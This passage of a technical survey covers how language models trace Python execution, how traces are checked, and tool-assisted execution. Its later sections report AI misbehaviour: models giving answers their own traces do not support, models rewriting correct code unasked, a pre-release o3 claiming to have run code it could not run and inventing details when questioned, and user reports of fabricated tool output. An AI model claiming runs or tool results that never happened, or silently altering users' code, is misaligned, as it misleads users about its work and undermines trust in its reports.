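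Complete rows let the model work out each row from the one above it. If the rows list only changes, the model has to find the latest value of each variable, which may be a hundred rows back. But with complete rows, the model may miscopy any value it restates. One compromise is to list the changes and add a complete row every ten steps, which comes to about 400 values in this example.

*NEXT* (Ni, Allamanis and colleagues, 2024) uses a compact record of variable changes from real runs. It writes each change as a numbered comment beside the line that made it, and replaces the middle passes of a loop with dots. With this format, 95% of the paper's examples fitted into a window of about 2,000 tokens, compared with 60% in the format of Nye and colleagues. *NEXT* could safely leave out the middle passes because an interpreter had already computed them. A model that builds its own table and skips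 those passes would have to work them out without writing anything down.

Writing one row per pass instead of one per line shortens the table for `total` from nine rows to five. This is fine when the loop body is a single addition, but risky for code like the faulty bubble sort, because a model that writes only the result of each pass can record a correctly swapped pair without tracing the individual lines.

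Loops need an explicit counter even if the program doesn't have one. Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, give the example `for c in ('a', 'b', 'a')`. Because `'a'` appears twice, a row that contains only `c = 'a'` doesn't show whether the loop continues or ends. They added an entry that counts the items the loop has used.

The table can show short lists in full. For a long list, it takes less text to write only the changed position, such as `v[3] = 8`, and restate the list at the end of each pass. Each function call needs its own table because it has its own variables and may reuse a name like `i`. The last row of that table holds the returned value. An exception gets a row with its type, and the table ends there unless the code handles it. In the version of `total` that runs one step too far, the model has to fill in `xs[i]`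 when `i` is 4, but the list has no such item.

A request that follows these choices might read as follows. It is untested.

> Number the lines of the code. Then make a table with columns for the step, the line, every variable, every list item the code reads and the loop condition. Each time a line runs, add a row showing every value after the line has run, even if the value did not change. If a line raises an exception that the code does not handle, write the exception's type and stop. Take your answer from the last row.

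### The same model with four formats

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues compared several formats by training Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, on each. The training data came from about 300,000 Python functions with an average of six inputs each, which gave more than 1.5 million runs. Another Llama model wrote some of the inputs, and a fuzzer, a program that automatically generates many varied inputs, supplied the rest. The researchers discarded inputs that caused errors, so the models never learned what a crash looks like in a trace.

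The formats were:

- direct prediction, in which the model writes only the output
- a scratchpad in the format of Nye and colleagues, with all local variables at every line
- a compact scratchpad, in which it writes only the variables that changed
- a dynamic scratchpad, in which it sees the code and one complete state, writes the next state, and then continues from that new state without seeing the earlier ones

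The researchers tested the dynamic scratchpad with two step sizes, a line of code and a single bytecode instruction. Bytecode instructions are the smaller operations into which Python translates each line. To run `s = s + xs[i]`, for example, Python fetches `s`, `xs` and `i` separately, looks up the item, adds it to `s` and stores the result.

They used CRUXEval and a second set of just under 100 functions with nested loops, taken from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises.

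| Correct outputs after training (%) | CRUXEval | MBPP, nested loops |
|---|---|---|
| direct prediction | 49.3 | 47.3 |
| scratchpad | 78.7 | 64.5 |
| compact scratchpad | 79.7 | 77.4 |
| dynamic, one line at a time | 73.3 | 73.1 |
| dynamic, one instruction at a time | 73.5 | 78.5 |

Writing out the states helped a great deal whatever the format. Full and compact scratchpads did about equally well on CRUXEval, where a typical successful run had around ten lines. On the MBPP functions, where runs were several times longer, the compact scratchpad scored 13 points higher. The full scratchpad's successful runs there were also shorter, averaging 58 lines compared with 74 for the compact one. The full format uses up the models' 8,192-token limit sooner, which may explain part of the difference.

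When the compact scratchpad also covered the functions that a program calls, its MBPP score rose to 80.6%. The increase is only about three programs, so it is weak evidence for tracing nested calls in full.

The dynamic scratchpad was about five points behind on CRUXEval, and Armengol-Estapé and colleagues attribute this mainly to strings. To find the seventh character of a string, a model given only the current state has to count from the beginning each time. A model given the whole history also has a record that it used the sixth character in the previous pass. A column for the current item, like `xs[i]` in the table above, shows which item the model reached, though the model still has to count.

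### Runs of thousands of steps

The dynamic format was much better on long runs. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tested three functions: one counts the steps of a Collatz sequence, one runs a counter made of four True/False variables, and one computes Fibonacci numbers. They renamed all three to `f` to give the model fewer hints. Inputs went up to 103 for Fibonacci and 3,038 for the other two.

| Correct runs | Collatz | Binary counter | Fibonacci |
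|---|---|---|---|
| direct prediction | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| scratchpad | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| compact scratchpad | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| dynamic, one line at a time | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 5 of 5 |

The dynamic model's longest success was on the binary counter, where it predicted 14,055 states in a row without a mistake. That is little evidence of how it would do on ordinary code. On CRUXEval the same model got 96.3% of individual states completely right, and at that rate even 200 correct states in a row would be very unlikely. The counter's steps must be far easier, since they only switch a few values between True and False. Length wasn't the only obstacle, because the model failed on 2,620 states in both of the first two tasks but succeeded on 3,038.

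The researchers also trained a version that could jump ahead by up to ten lines. It matched the line-by-line version on Collatz using about 39% of the steps, but it got only one run right on the binary counter, and its accuracy on CRUXEval was 60.8%. Skipping rows is therefore risky even for a model trained to do it.

### Meta's Code World Model

Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) did this kind of training on a much larger scale in *CWM*. Code World Model is an open model with 32 billion parameters, and its training data included traces of more than 120 million Python functions. The team also had a Llama model write solutions to contest problems, kept a balance of correct and incorrect ones, and traced about 33,000 of them. Code World Model was therefore trained on many traces of faulty programs.

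Each entry in the trace contains the local variables just before a line runs, followed by the line itself. Two dots stand for a value that hasn't changed. There are four kinds of entry: call, line, return and exception. The beginning and end of the run of `total` would look roughly like this, with plain words in place of the model's special markers:

```text
call    {"xs": "[4, 7, 2, 5]"}              def total(xs):
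line    {"xs": ".."}                        s = 0
line    {"xs": "..", "s": "0"}              for i in range(1, len(xs)):
line    {"xs": "..", "s": "..", "i": "1"}   s = s + xs[i]
line    {"xs": "..", "s": "7", "i": ".."}   for i in range(1, len(xs)):
...
return  return s                            "14"
```

In a separate experiment with 8-billion-parameter models, adding traces to the training data raised accuracy on CRUXEval output prediction from 44.6% to 73.9% but made no difference to how well the models fixed bugs in real software projects.

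The full model can answer CRUXEval questions with a trace or by reasoning in ordinary language, which makes it a useful comparison of the two:

| Correct outputs on CRUXEval (%) | Before reinforcement learning | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| direct answer | 67.8 | 66.6 |
| written reasoning | 83.3 | 94.3 |
| full trace | 87.3 | 87.7 |

The trace was more accurate than free reasoning at first. After the model went through reinforcement learning on software, contest programming and mathematics, all of which it solved by reasoning in ordinary language, free reasoning became much more accurate than the trace. Free reasoning also used more than twice as much text, averaging 1,164 tokens against 497. The trace entries could be even shorter without the copied line of code, which took 11.2 tokens on average, in addition to 11.7 for the values.

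### Where its traces go wrong

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined the model's failures. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the model correctly answered 85.0% of CRUXEval and 91.4% of a set of questions based on HumanEval. Almost half of the failures on the HumanEval questions were traces that reached the token limit.

Most of the other errors involved strings. Strings made up 46% of the outputs in CRUXEval but 73% of the ones the model got wrong. Rahmani blames the way models divide text into tokens. The separator `-.` is a single token by itself, but in `a-.-.b` the same characters fall into different tokens, so the model doesn't find the separator when it has to split the string. Rahmani also tested simple functions nested inside one another. The model made no errors on the 70 programs that used numbers, lists or other non-string data, even at five levels of nesting. With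 strings, it got 75% right at two levels and 25% at five. It averaged 95% on the string functions when they were used alone, so if the errors were independent, it would have got about 79% right at five levels.

Breaking nested expressions into separate steps raised the CRUXEval score to 90.4%. But Rahmani changed only the programs the model had already failed, so the score could only go up. The result still supports giving each small operation its own row in the table when a line does several things to a string.

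On long runs, the model usually failed for a different reason: it miswrote the next line of code, then correctly applied the miswritten line. Rahmani gave it programs that repeatedly shuffle the values of five variables for 8 to 128 steps, and accuracy collapsed beyond 64. When Rahmani supplied the right line at each step, the model still got the final values right in 90% of the 128-step runs.

These shuffles have no obvious purpose, so the miswritten lines can't show whether a program's apparent intent affects how a model copies it. But in `total`, a model could similarly miscopy line 4 as the more common `for i in range(len(xs))`, silently repairing the code. Every later row would be consistent with the miscopied line, and the answer would be 18. Writing line numbers instead of code avoids miscopying, but the model then has to look back at the listing to see what each line does. For a program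 without loops or branches, a person can fill in the line column in advance.

### Asking a model that has no such training

A gain from training on traces doesn't show that asking an ordinary model for a table helps. When Armengol-Estapé and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B for the complete next state before training it on traces, it was correct only 10.6% of the time. Its direct answers on CRUXEval were right 37.8% of the time, so a table in that format would probably have made its answers worse. Current models are much stronger, and the format was unusual, but the 10.6% figure shows how much of the later success came from training.

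Jojic, Wang and Jojic (2023) provide the main evidence that prompting alone can work, in *GPT is becoming a Turing machine*, though they tested models that are now obsolete. They gave a GPT-3 model one worked run of bubble sort on the list 2, 3, 1, 5, which restated the list and the number of swaps so far in exactly the same words after every comparison. The model then had to count the swaps for 100 new lists of five digits. It got 74% right with this prompt and 100% with a second version that also included the loop counter in every state. The best ordinary prompt reached 27%, and always guessing the most common number would have given 23%. The two worked-run prompts also differed in other wording, so the counter may not explain all of the improvement.

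The researchers also tested an algorithm that fills a grid to find the longest series of letters that two strings share in the same order. With a rigid prompt, the GPT-3 model got 93% right. GPT-4, a stronger model, got 49% when they only asked it to run the algorithm and 69% when they also asked for intermediate steps. GPT-4 handled similar requests differently, showing only the first and last grids for one input and several of the grids in between for another.

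They advised keeping the variables in a fixed order, restating all of them, and putting the reason before the action. "Because 4<2 is false we swap" is better than "we swap because 4<2 is false", since the model writes from left to right. In the table at the start of this section, the loop condition likewise has the comparison before the "yes" or "no".

Repetition can also cause errors. Jojic and colleagues had the model complete the phrase "Because 2<1 is" after a number of true statements such as "Because 2<3 is true". After about seven of these, the model was as likely to write "true" as "false". A long column of "yes" could similarly lead a model to write another "yes" when the loop should end. They addressed this by deleting everything between the prompt and the latest state, an early form of the dynamic scratchpad. This made long runs possible, but the score on bubble sort fell from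 100% to 95%.

The algorithms in these tests were correct, and the model had a worked run to imitate. Another of the prompts comes closer to literal execution. It consists of fragments of runs, one of which gives the unsorted list 6, 7, 3, 5 as the final result because the recorded state meets the algorithm's stopping condition. Such an example might teach a model to follow the recorded state rather than output the expected result, but it wasn't tested on faulty code.

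None of the studies in this section compares a table with a free trace on buggy programs or counts intended answers. Ni and colleagues gave models buggy programs with a real trace and asked for a repair. Across six models without special training, including the trace raised the average share of successful repairs from 26.5% to 31.3% on one set of programs and from 44.1% to 48.4% on another. This suggests that reading true values helps somewhat, but reading them is easier than producing them.

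One of their programs illustrates a possible weakness of tables. It is meant to separate odd numbers from even ones, but it puts the odd numbers into `even_list`. A model tracking it in a table has to write 1, 3 and 5 in a column headed `even_list`. Headings such as `a` and `b` would remove this misleading cue, although neutral names can also make a program harder to follow.

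## Judging whether a written trace is a real execution

A trace can look careful without describing the program's run, and a model can write a correct trace and then report something else. Here are four replies a model could give about `total([4, 7, 2, 5])`, using the version whose loop starts at 1:

| Trace | Values of i | s after each pass | Reported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 9, 14 | 14 |
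| abandoned | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 9, 14 | 18 |
| bent | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4, 11, 13, 18 | 18 |
| lucky | 3, 2, 1 | 5, 7, 14 | 14 |

The abandoned trace is correct up to its last row, but the model reports the intended answer instead. The bent trace reaches 18 because it starts the loop in the wrong place. The lucky trace runs the loop backwards and still gets 14 because order doesn't matter in addition. If the function joined strings instead of adding numbers, the same misreading would give a wrong output.

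No single check catches all three faults:

| Check | Abandoned | Bent | Lucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| compare the answer with the real output | caught | caught | missed |
| compare the answer with the last value of s | caught | missed | missed |
| redo each addition | missed | missed | missed |
| compare each row with the code | missed | caught | caught |

Redoing the additions would catch another kind of bent trace, one that has the right values of `i` but gives 9 + 5 as 18.

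### Does the answer come from the trace?

A model can ignore its trace when it writes the answer, because the program is still in the prompt. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) measured how much the answer depends on the trace. They had twelve open models, with any built-in reasoning mode switched off, write a line-by-line trace and an answer for each of 788 CRUXEval questions. The answer matched the one implied by the trace in 23% of cases for the least consistent model, a small Llama, and in 74% for the largest, Qwen3-235B.

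The researchers then edited the traces, putting errors into correct traces and correcting wrong ones. For example, one function adds 1 to its input and returns twice the result, so an input of 3 gives `y = 4` and an output of 8. They changed the 4 in the trace to a 7 and had the model write only the final answer, which would be 14 if the model worked from the trace. Qwen3-235B gave the answer implied by the edited trace only 17% of the time. Across the twelve models, the answer matched the trace both before and after the edit in 13% to 43% of cases.

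Somov and colleagues conclude that the larger Qwen models bypass the trace and compute the answer from the function. A model that ignores a false row and returns 8 has still given the literal answer, so bypassing the trace isn't always a fault. But it makes a correct trace weak evidence of where the answer came from. The experiment can't show how often a model would take its answer from a name like `total`, because CRUXEval uses neutral names.

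Stronger instructions barely helped. Qwen3 8B stayed at 30% even when the prompt called the trace "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", so a request to copy the answer from the end of the trace may help less than hoped. But making the model pass its trace to a tool that computed the answer removed most of the loss after editing. With a state table, a short program can do something similar by reading the returned value from the last row, which is 14 for the abandoned trace, and ignoring whatever the model writes below it.

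### Nine classes of error

In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) read the traces behind wrong answers to find where the reasoning failed. They used 427 Python reference solutions, 164 from HumanEval+ and 263 from medium or hard LiveCodeBench problems. Each program had 12 inputs: five regular ones from the benchmark's own tests, five edge cases such as empty strings or the largest permitted number, and two invalid inputs that make the program crash, such as a missing argument.

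Four reasoning models from 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet) wrote out their steps and predicted the results, making 20,496 predictions in total. Accuracy varied by model, benchmark and input type, from 85.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet on invalid LiveCodeBench inputs to 98% for o4-mini on invalid HumanEval+ inputs. The o4-mini model scored almost as high on regular LiveCodeBench inputs. Every model made more mistakes on edge cases than on regular inputs.

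For each wrong answer, three of the researchers independently marked the statement where the trace first departed from the real run, and the reason the trace as a whole failed. On regular and edge inputs, about half of the failures began at a basic statement such as an assignment or a calculation, and about a tenth at a `print` statement. The reasons fell into nine classes. Adding up the paper's counts for these inputs gives 1,400 failures:

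| Class of error | Failures | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| computation | 670 | 48% | working out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 |
| indexing | 127 | 9% | reading `range(-11, 0, -1)`, which is empty, as −11 to −1 |
| misreported final output | 116 | 8% | reaching "aaayyyaba" and reporting "aaayyyaab" |
| skipped statements | 113 | 8% | leaving out updates inside a loop |
| unverified logic | 99 | 7% | treating 2639 as prime without checking (it is 7 × 13 × 29) |
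| misread input | 97 | 7% | getting the length of the input wrong |
| control flow | 89 | 6% | judging a false `if` condition to be true |
| built-in functions | 55 | 4% | giving a wrong MD5 hash |
| hallucination | 34 | 2% | claiming that a slow program exceeds its time limit |

The paper's text ranks control flow second, but its own counts put it seventh.

When a program has a bug, three of these classes could easily include cases where the model gave the intended answer instead of the actual output. If the model abandoned its trace and gave the intended answer, the failure would count as a misreported final output. A model that skips statements may fill the gap by guessing from what the loop seems to be for. Unverified logic includes plausible conclusions that the model never checked, such as assuming that `total` adds every item. Together, the three classes account for 328 failures, or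 23%.

Indexing errors, such as misreading `range(1, len(xs))`, can lead a model to the answer the code was meant to give instead of the one it gives. Control-flow errors can too, as when GPT-4 invented an exception to the bracket checker's first condition. Computation errors, misread inputs and mistakes about built-in functions are usually just slips. But "9 + 5 = 18" looks like an arithmetic slip and happens to give the intended answer, so the value a model reaches matters as much as the class of error.

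Because the programs were correct, none of the 1,400 failures can be an intended answer. Abdollahi and colleagues read only the traces that ended in wrong outputs, so they missed any that reached the right output despite a mistake. Their counts show where traces tend to go wrong, but not how often a program's apparent intent causes the error.

They also tested a remedy for computation errors. For a random sample of failures, they wrote a short Python expression for the calculation the model had got wrong and ran it. They then gave the model the result and the correct part of its trace, and asked it to finish. Errors fell from 439 to 181, which the paper reports as a 58% reduction. In the remaining cases, the model failed to use the supplied value, made other mistakes in loops or branches, or introduced new errors.

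In this test, people had already found the mistake and written the calculation by hand. The test also didn't include a comparison where the model just tried again, so some of the improvement may come from the second attempt. A calculator can't help with the bent trace of `total`, because 4 + 7 + 2 + 5 does equal 18.

### Coherent traces that end in the wrong output

A checker can also test whether the steps of a trace follow from one another. *Assessing Coherency and Consistency of Code Execution Reasoning by Large Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering, calls a simulation coherent if it complies with "commonsense execution logic", even if its values are wrong. By that definition, a trace of `total` that computes 7 + 2 as 8 and continues to 13 should count as coherent, because each step still uses the value from the previous one. A trace should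 count as incoherent if it ends with `s = 14` but returns 18, or if it finds a loop condition false but runs the loop anyway.

Sixteen models, including three reasoning models, simulated programs from HumanEval. Of their simulations, 81.42% were coherent, but only 46.92% of the coherent ones ended in the right output. Coherence is therefore a poor test of whether an answer is correct, and the bent trace of `total` would probably pass it.

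The measure is more useful for spotting right outputs that don't follow from the simulation. These suggest the model took a shortcut, hallucinated or had seen the answer in training. The frontier models in the study, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, had the most incoherent reasoning, which the paper attributes mostly to natural-language shortcuts. Such a shortcut can lead to the right output on HumanEval's working programs, but on a buggy program it would lead to the output the programmer intended instead of the one the code produces. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 are now old, and newer models may behave differently.

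The models were also inconsistent from one test to another. The researchers compared performance on tests that follow the same or different paths through a program, and classed the consistency as random in 48.87% of cases and weak in 45.37%. A correct trace on one input is therefore little evidence that the model will trace the next one correctly.

### Right answers from flawed reasoning

A model can predict the right output through faulty reasoning, and someone has to read the traces to find these cases. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska had programming experts do this for nine models in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* The paper counts reasoning as sound if the model predicts the right output and correctly describes both the control flow (which lines run, and in what order) and the data flow (how values pass from the input to the output).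 The experts read the replies to 479 LiveCodeBench questions without knowing which model had written them, and labelled each reply three times if it led to a correct output.

| Model | Correct outputs (%) | Share of these based on flawed reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 38.6 | 55.1 |
| Mistral | 32.6 | 50.0 |
| CodeGemma | 33.2 | 44.7 |
| GraniteCode | 34.9 | 43.1 |
| SemCoder | 48.0 | 16.1 |
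| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 0.2 |

For the four models at the top, about half or fewer of the correct outputs came with a correct trace. Most of the models could try again after a wrong answer, which gave them more chances to guess. At the other end, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 date from late 2025, and the paper warns that they may have seen the 2024 benchmark in training. A model that remembers a program and its explanation could describe the run correctly without working it out. The 0.2% figure suggests that lucky traces are rare on programs like these, but they could be more common on unfamiliar code.

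The researchers also rewrote the programs in five ways that keep the output the same. They renamed variables, mirrored comparisons, swapped the branches of `if` statements, turned `for` loops into `while` loops, and unrolled loops by writing the last pass or two separately after the loop. Unrolling lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 97% to 29% and Gemini 3's from 100% to 30%.

Those drops are hard to interpret because many programs have no suitable loop to unroll. If those programs counted as failures, even a perfect model would score low, which would explain why the two strongest models ended up at almost the same level. Spiess and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro still got 96% right on restructured CRUXEval programs. Renaming gives a cleaner comparison, since it should be possible in nearly every program. GPT-5.2 rose slightly to 98.5% after renaming, while Gemini 3 fell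 to 68%.

A high score after training that rewards only correct answers doesn't guarantee that a model's traces are real executions. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) describes a verifier for written traces of A\*, a standard method of finding a path through a maze. The verifier replays every operation in the trace, flags any that are invalid, and reports a mismatch if the model's final path differs from the one the operations produce. *Position* (2025) reports that models trained on traces that didn't match their mazes found more correct paths after further training, although very few of their traces were valid.

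### Comparing the trace with a real one

Comparing a model's trace with a real one shows whether the model deserves trust on code that nobody can run. *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (2025) recorded real traces with Snoop, a Python debugging tool that logs each executed line, each function call and return, and the updated values. Python can also record a trace without extra tools:

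```python
import sys

def record(f, *args):
    rows = []
    def watch(frame, event, arg):
        if frame.f_code is f.__code__:
            values = {k: repr(v) for k, v in frame.f_locals.items()}
            rows.append((event, frame.f_lineno, values))
            return watch
    sys.settrace(watch)
    try:
        rows.append(("result", f(*args)))
    except Exception as error:
        rows.append(("crash", type(error).__name__))
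    finally:
        sys.settrace(None)
    return rows
```

Calling `record(total, [4, 7, 2, 5])` lists the line number and all variables just before each line runs, and then the result or error type at the end. If a state table gives values after each line, each of its rows should match the values in the recorder's next entry.

The first row that differs from the real run is where the trace went wrong. In the bent trace, `s = 0` matches the real run, but then `i` is 0 instead of 1. The later rows differ only because of that mistake. The number of rows has to match as well, or a trace that stops early could pass.

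Recording the repaired program, `total_fixed`, on the same input also helps. The bent trace matches that recording row for row, so the model has in effect run the repaired program. A trace containing 7 + 2 = 8 matches neither program's recording and is more likely to be an arithmetic mistake. This comparison is especially useful for functions that return only True or False.

*CWM* scored its model's traces against real ones in this way. More than 96% of the predicted lines and states matched exactly, but at that rate about a third of ten-row traces could still contain an error. Correcting a model's trace may not correct its answer. In experiments by Somov and colleagues, models were generally less likely to follow a correction than an error the researchers introduced.

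### Checking when nothing can be run

Sometimes the program needs a missing library, or the "program" is a written procedure for people. A reader can then check the trace against the text:

1. Each quoted line is the same as the line in the program. Miswritten lines caused most of the failures in the long traces that Rahmani examined.
2. The loop variable takes the values that the loop's first line gives it, and no pass is missing.
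3. Each row follows from the one before when the reader applies the line to the earlier values.
4. The branch taken matches the condition.
5. The answer equals the returned value in the last row.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska give a program that shows why conditions need their own check. It starts with a set containing only the number 1 and repeats a loop while the set has fewer than `n` items. When `n` is 1, the condition is 1 < 1, so the loop never runs and the function returns 1. Qwen2.5-Coder wrote that because `n` is 1, "the loop will run once". It then added 2 to the set and answered 3. The addition is correct, but the program doesn't perform it when `n` is 1.

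The last item on the list is separate because the answer can be wrong even when every step is correct. *VeryTrace* (2026), a system for verifying written reasoning, also checks the conclusion separately, after the individual steps. If a reply has no trace, as in lazy execution, there is nothing to check. If the model claims to have run the code, the reader has to check the tool's log instead.

Someone checking a trace by hand can also put the error in the wrong place. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a faulty step may look plausible and raise suspicion only through its later effects. A reader of the bent trace might notice nothing until `s` reaches 18, although the error came at `i = 0`. When a row looks wrong, the reader should work back through the earlier rows before correcting it.

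The reader may also expect `total` to add everything and so overlook the same character the model did. Covering the function's name and description should reduce that risk. A second model could check the trace, but it might repeat the first one's misreading, since models often missed the mistakes in Gu and colleagues' counterfeits. One untested precaution is to show the second model a single line of code and the values before it, without the function's name or the proposed next row, and ask for the values afterwards.

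## Running the code in a real interpreter

A Python interpreter that receives `total(xs)` and the list [4, 7, 2, 5] returns 14. It doesn't make addition errors or skip or repeat steps in a long loop, so nobody has to check its trace row by row, but someone still has to check which program it received.

People speak of "letting the model run the code" for two different arrangements. In one, software passes the user's program to the interpreter unchanged. In the other, which includes program of thoughts, the model writes a new program to answer a question and the interpreter runs that. A chat window shows both as a block of code followed by a result. A model that has to say what `total([4, 7, 2, 5])` returns might send any of these:

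| Code the interpreter receives | Result |
|---|---|
| the user's program, followed by the call | 14 |
| a retyped copy in which the loop says `range(len(xs))` | 18 |
| `print(sum([4, 7, 2, 5]))` | 18 |

Python computes all three results correctly. But each result is only correct for the program the interpreter was given, and in the last two rows that program isn't the user's. This mistake is also harder to suspect than a wrong simulation, because the 18 came from a real run.

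### Program of thoughts and PAL

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, had language models answer mathematics questions by writing programs, because the models often planned a solution well but got the arithmetic wrong. Their prompt contained four to eight questions, each answered with a short Python program instead of a worked explanation. The model wrote a similar program for the new question, and Python ran it. For a question about an interest rate, the model only had to write a cubic equation, which an algebra library then solved.

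Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) proposed nearly the same method in *PAL* (Program-Aided Language models) and tried it on 13 tasks. Both groups mainly used Codex, OpenAI's code model at the time.

| Correct answers with Codex (%) | Chain of thought | Model writes a program |
|---|---|---|
| average of seven maths and finance sets (Chen and colleagues) | 56.7 | 68.9 |
| FinQA, financial questions (Chen and colleagues) | 40.4 | 64.5 |
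| GSM8K, school maths (Gao and colleagues) | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| GSM-Hard, the same with larger numbers (Gao and colleagues) | 23.1 | 61.2 |
| counting objects of one kind (Gao and colleagues) | 73.0 | 96.7 |

For GSM-Hard, Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each school math question with a random number of up to seven digits. They compared the chains of thought for 25 questions before and after the change, and in 16 cases the reasoning was nearly identical. Most of the failures therefore came from the arithmetic, which the interpreter takes over. The gain from using programs was smaller for a stronger model on easier questions. Chen and colleagues measured GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K at 92.0% with chain of thought and 97.2% with programs.

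Correcting a model's arithmetic with a calculator helped much less than running a whole program. When Chen and colleagues used a calculator to correct the arithmetic in Codex's chains of thought, its GSM8K score rose from 63.1% to 65.4%. With program of thoughts, it scored 71.6%. They attribute the calculator's small gain to the rigid way the correction worked. Correcting individual calculations can help more when a person selects them. In an experiment by Abdollahi and colleagues, this removed 58% of computation errors.

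Neither group designed its method to test the execution of given buggy code. Their questions contain no program for the model to misread, and the right answer is always the one the questioner intended. The scores measure how well a model turns a purpose into working code. Both papers recommend descriptive variable names, such as `num_apples_in_basket`, because such names tie the program to the question. That is sensible when the model writes the program, but if it is given a buggy `total` and works from the purpose, it will write `sum(xs)` instead of reproducing the bug.

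An interpreter guarantees that a program is executed correctly, but not that the model put the right data in it, as one of PAL's counting examples shows. The question lists furniture, fridges and food, and asks for the number of vegetables. The program contains the entries potato 2, cauliflower 1, lettuce 1, cabbage 1 and onion 2, which Python adds to get 7. The model selected these entries when it wrote the program. If it had left out the onions, Python would have added the remaining entries correctly and returned 5, which is the wrong answer.

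### Chain of Code

Li, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Chain of Code*, moved such decisions into the program itself. The model may call functions that nobody has written, such as `is_fruit(object)`. Python goes through the program line by line, and when a line fails, the model receives the question, the earlier lines and the history of the program state, and writes the next state. Python then continues from there. Their smallest example has three lines:

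```python
answer = 0
answer += is_sarcastic('you don\'t say')
answer += 1
```

Python sets `answer` to 0 and fails on the second line, because `is_sarcastic` doesn't exist. The model judges the remark sarcastic and changes the state to `answer = 1`. Python runs the last line and gets 2.

The test was BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that range from arithmetic to film recommendations, with an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 series. Chain of thought scored 72%. The other scores depend on who ran the program:

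| Who runs the program | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Python, with the model taking over single lines | 84 |
| Python alone | 48 |
| the model alone, writing out the program states | 63 |
| the model alone, writing only the answer | 57 |

Python alone did badly because many of the tasks involve judgements that are nearly impossible to write as code. The model alone scored 21 points lower than the mixed method, even when it wrote out the states.

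The method has a serious flaw for literal execution because it passes any line that raises an exception to the model, even if the exception comes from a bug. Li and colleagues didn't test buggy programs, but this follows from the method's rules. In the version of `total` that runs one step too far, the model would have to replace the `IndexError` with a next state, and the easiest choice is to leave `s` at 18, which is the intended answer. A safer version would list in advance the functions that need a judgement and treat every other exception as the result of the run.

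### Silent repair while copying

Many code tools accept only text that the model writes, so the model has to retype the user's program to run it. It can miscopy the program while retyping, just as it can in a trace that quotes each line of code. A repaired copy of `total` runs without an error, so nothing in the output shows that the model changed the code.

Research from 2026 shows how readily models edit code without need. It concerns debugging tasks, in which the prompt asks for a fix, so its figures aren't rates of silent repair during copying. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, asked models to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct:

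| Model | Programs left unchanged (%) | Programs that failed their tests afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.0 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 39.7 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.0 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 22.1 | 17.9 |

All of these models edited more than half of the programs. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to a common kind of training that rewards a model only when its program passes the tests. A small Qwen model left 31% of correct programs unchanged before such training and 19% after it. When they also rewarded the model for editing only the lines that needed it, the share rose to 48%, although none of the training programs was correct to begin with.

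A successful repair is the worst kind of edit for someone who wants the literal answer, because the program then outputs the intended answer instead. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 86% of the programs that really had a bug, each with one faulty line, so if it starts to repair a program while copying it, it will probably succeed.

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had two older, small models repeatedly look for bugs in the same C++ program without seeing the earlier versions. The 800 programs were correct and incorrect solutions from programming contests. In runs that began with a correct program, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke a working version in 16.5% of the steps when it rewrote the whole file and in 29.3% when it made one change at a time. It repaired a broken version in only 4.0% and 6.2% of the steps, respectively.

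They suggest that the difference arises because a model can often produce only one of the many correct versions of a program, and writes that version when it can rewrite the whole file. A model that retypes a program has the same opportunity to substitute its own version. This is a hypothesis, and an instruction to copy exactly may suppress the effect.

The stored pairs of buggy and fixed programs could be used to count how often a model copies a buggy program exactly, repairs it or alters it in some other way before running it. The experimenter would give the model a code tool and a buggy program, ask for the output, and save the code that the model sends to the tool. Running the altered programs on an input for which the buggy and fixed versions give different outputs would help to identify the repairs, since a repair returns the intended answer.

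### Runs that never happened

A model can also produce false claims that it ran code. In 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no code tool. The model's replies often included claims that it had run Python code, and when a user questioned a claim, it produced invented details to support it.

That model is now old, and the evidence on newer ones is thin. An unofficial web page, *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), collects users' reports about Anthropic's coding tool. One report describes invented output after part of a batch of simultaneous tool calls was cancelled. Such reports can't show how often this happens, because nobody counts the calls that went well, but they do suggest testing what a model does when a tool returns nothing.

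Perhaps more often, a model has a tool but doesn't use it. A six-line function looks easy enough to work out without one, and the answer is then a simulation with all the usual risks. If the reply doesn't say how the model got its result, the user can find out only from the tool's log.

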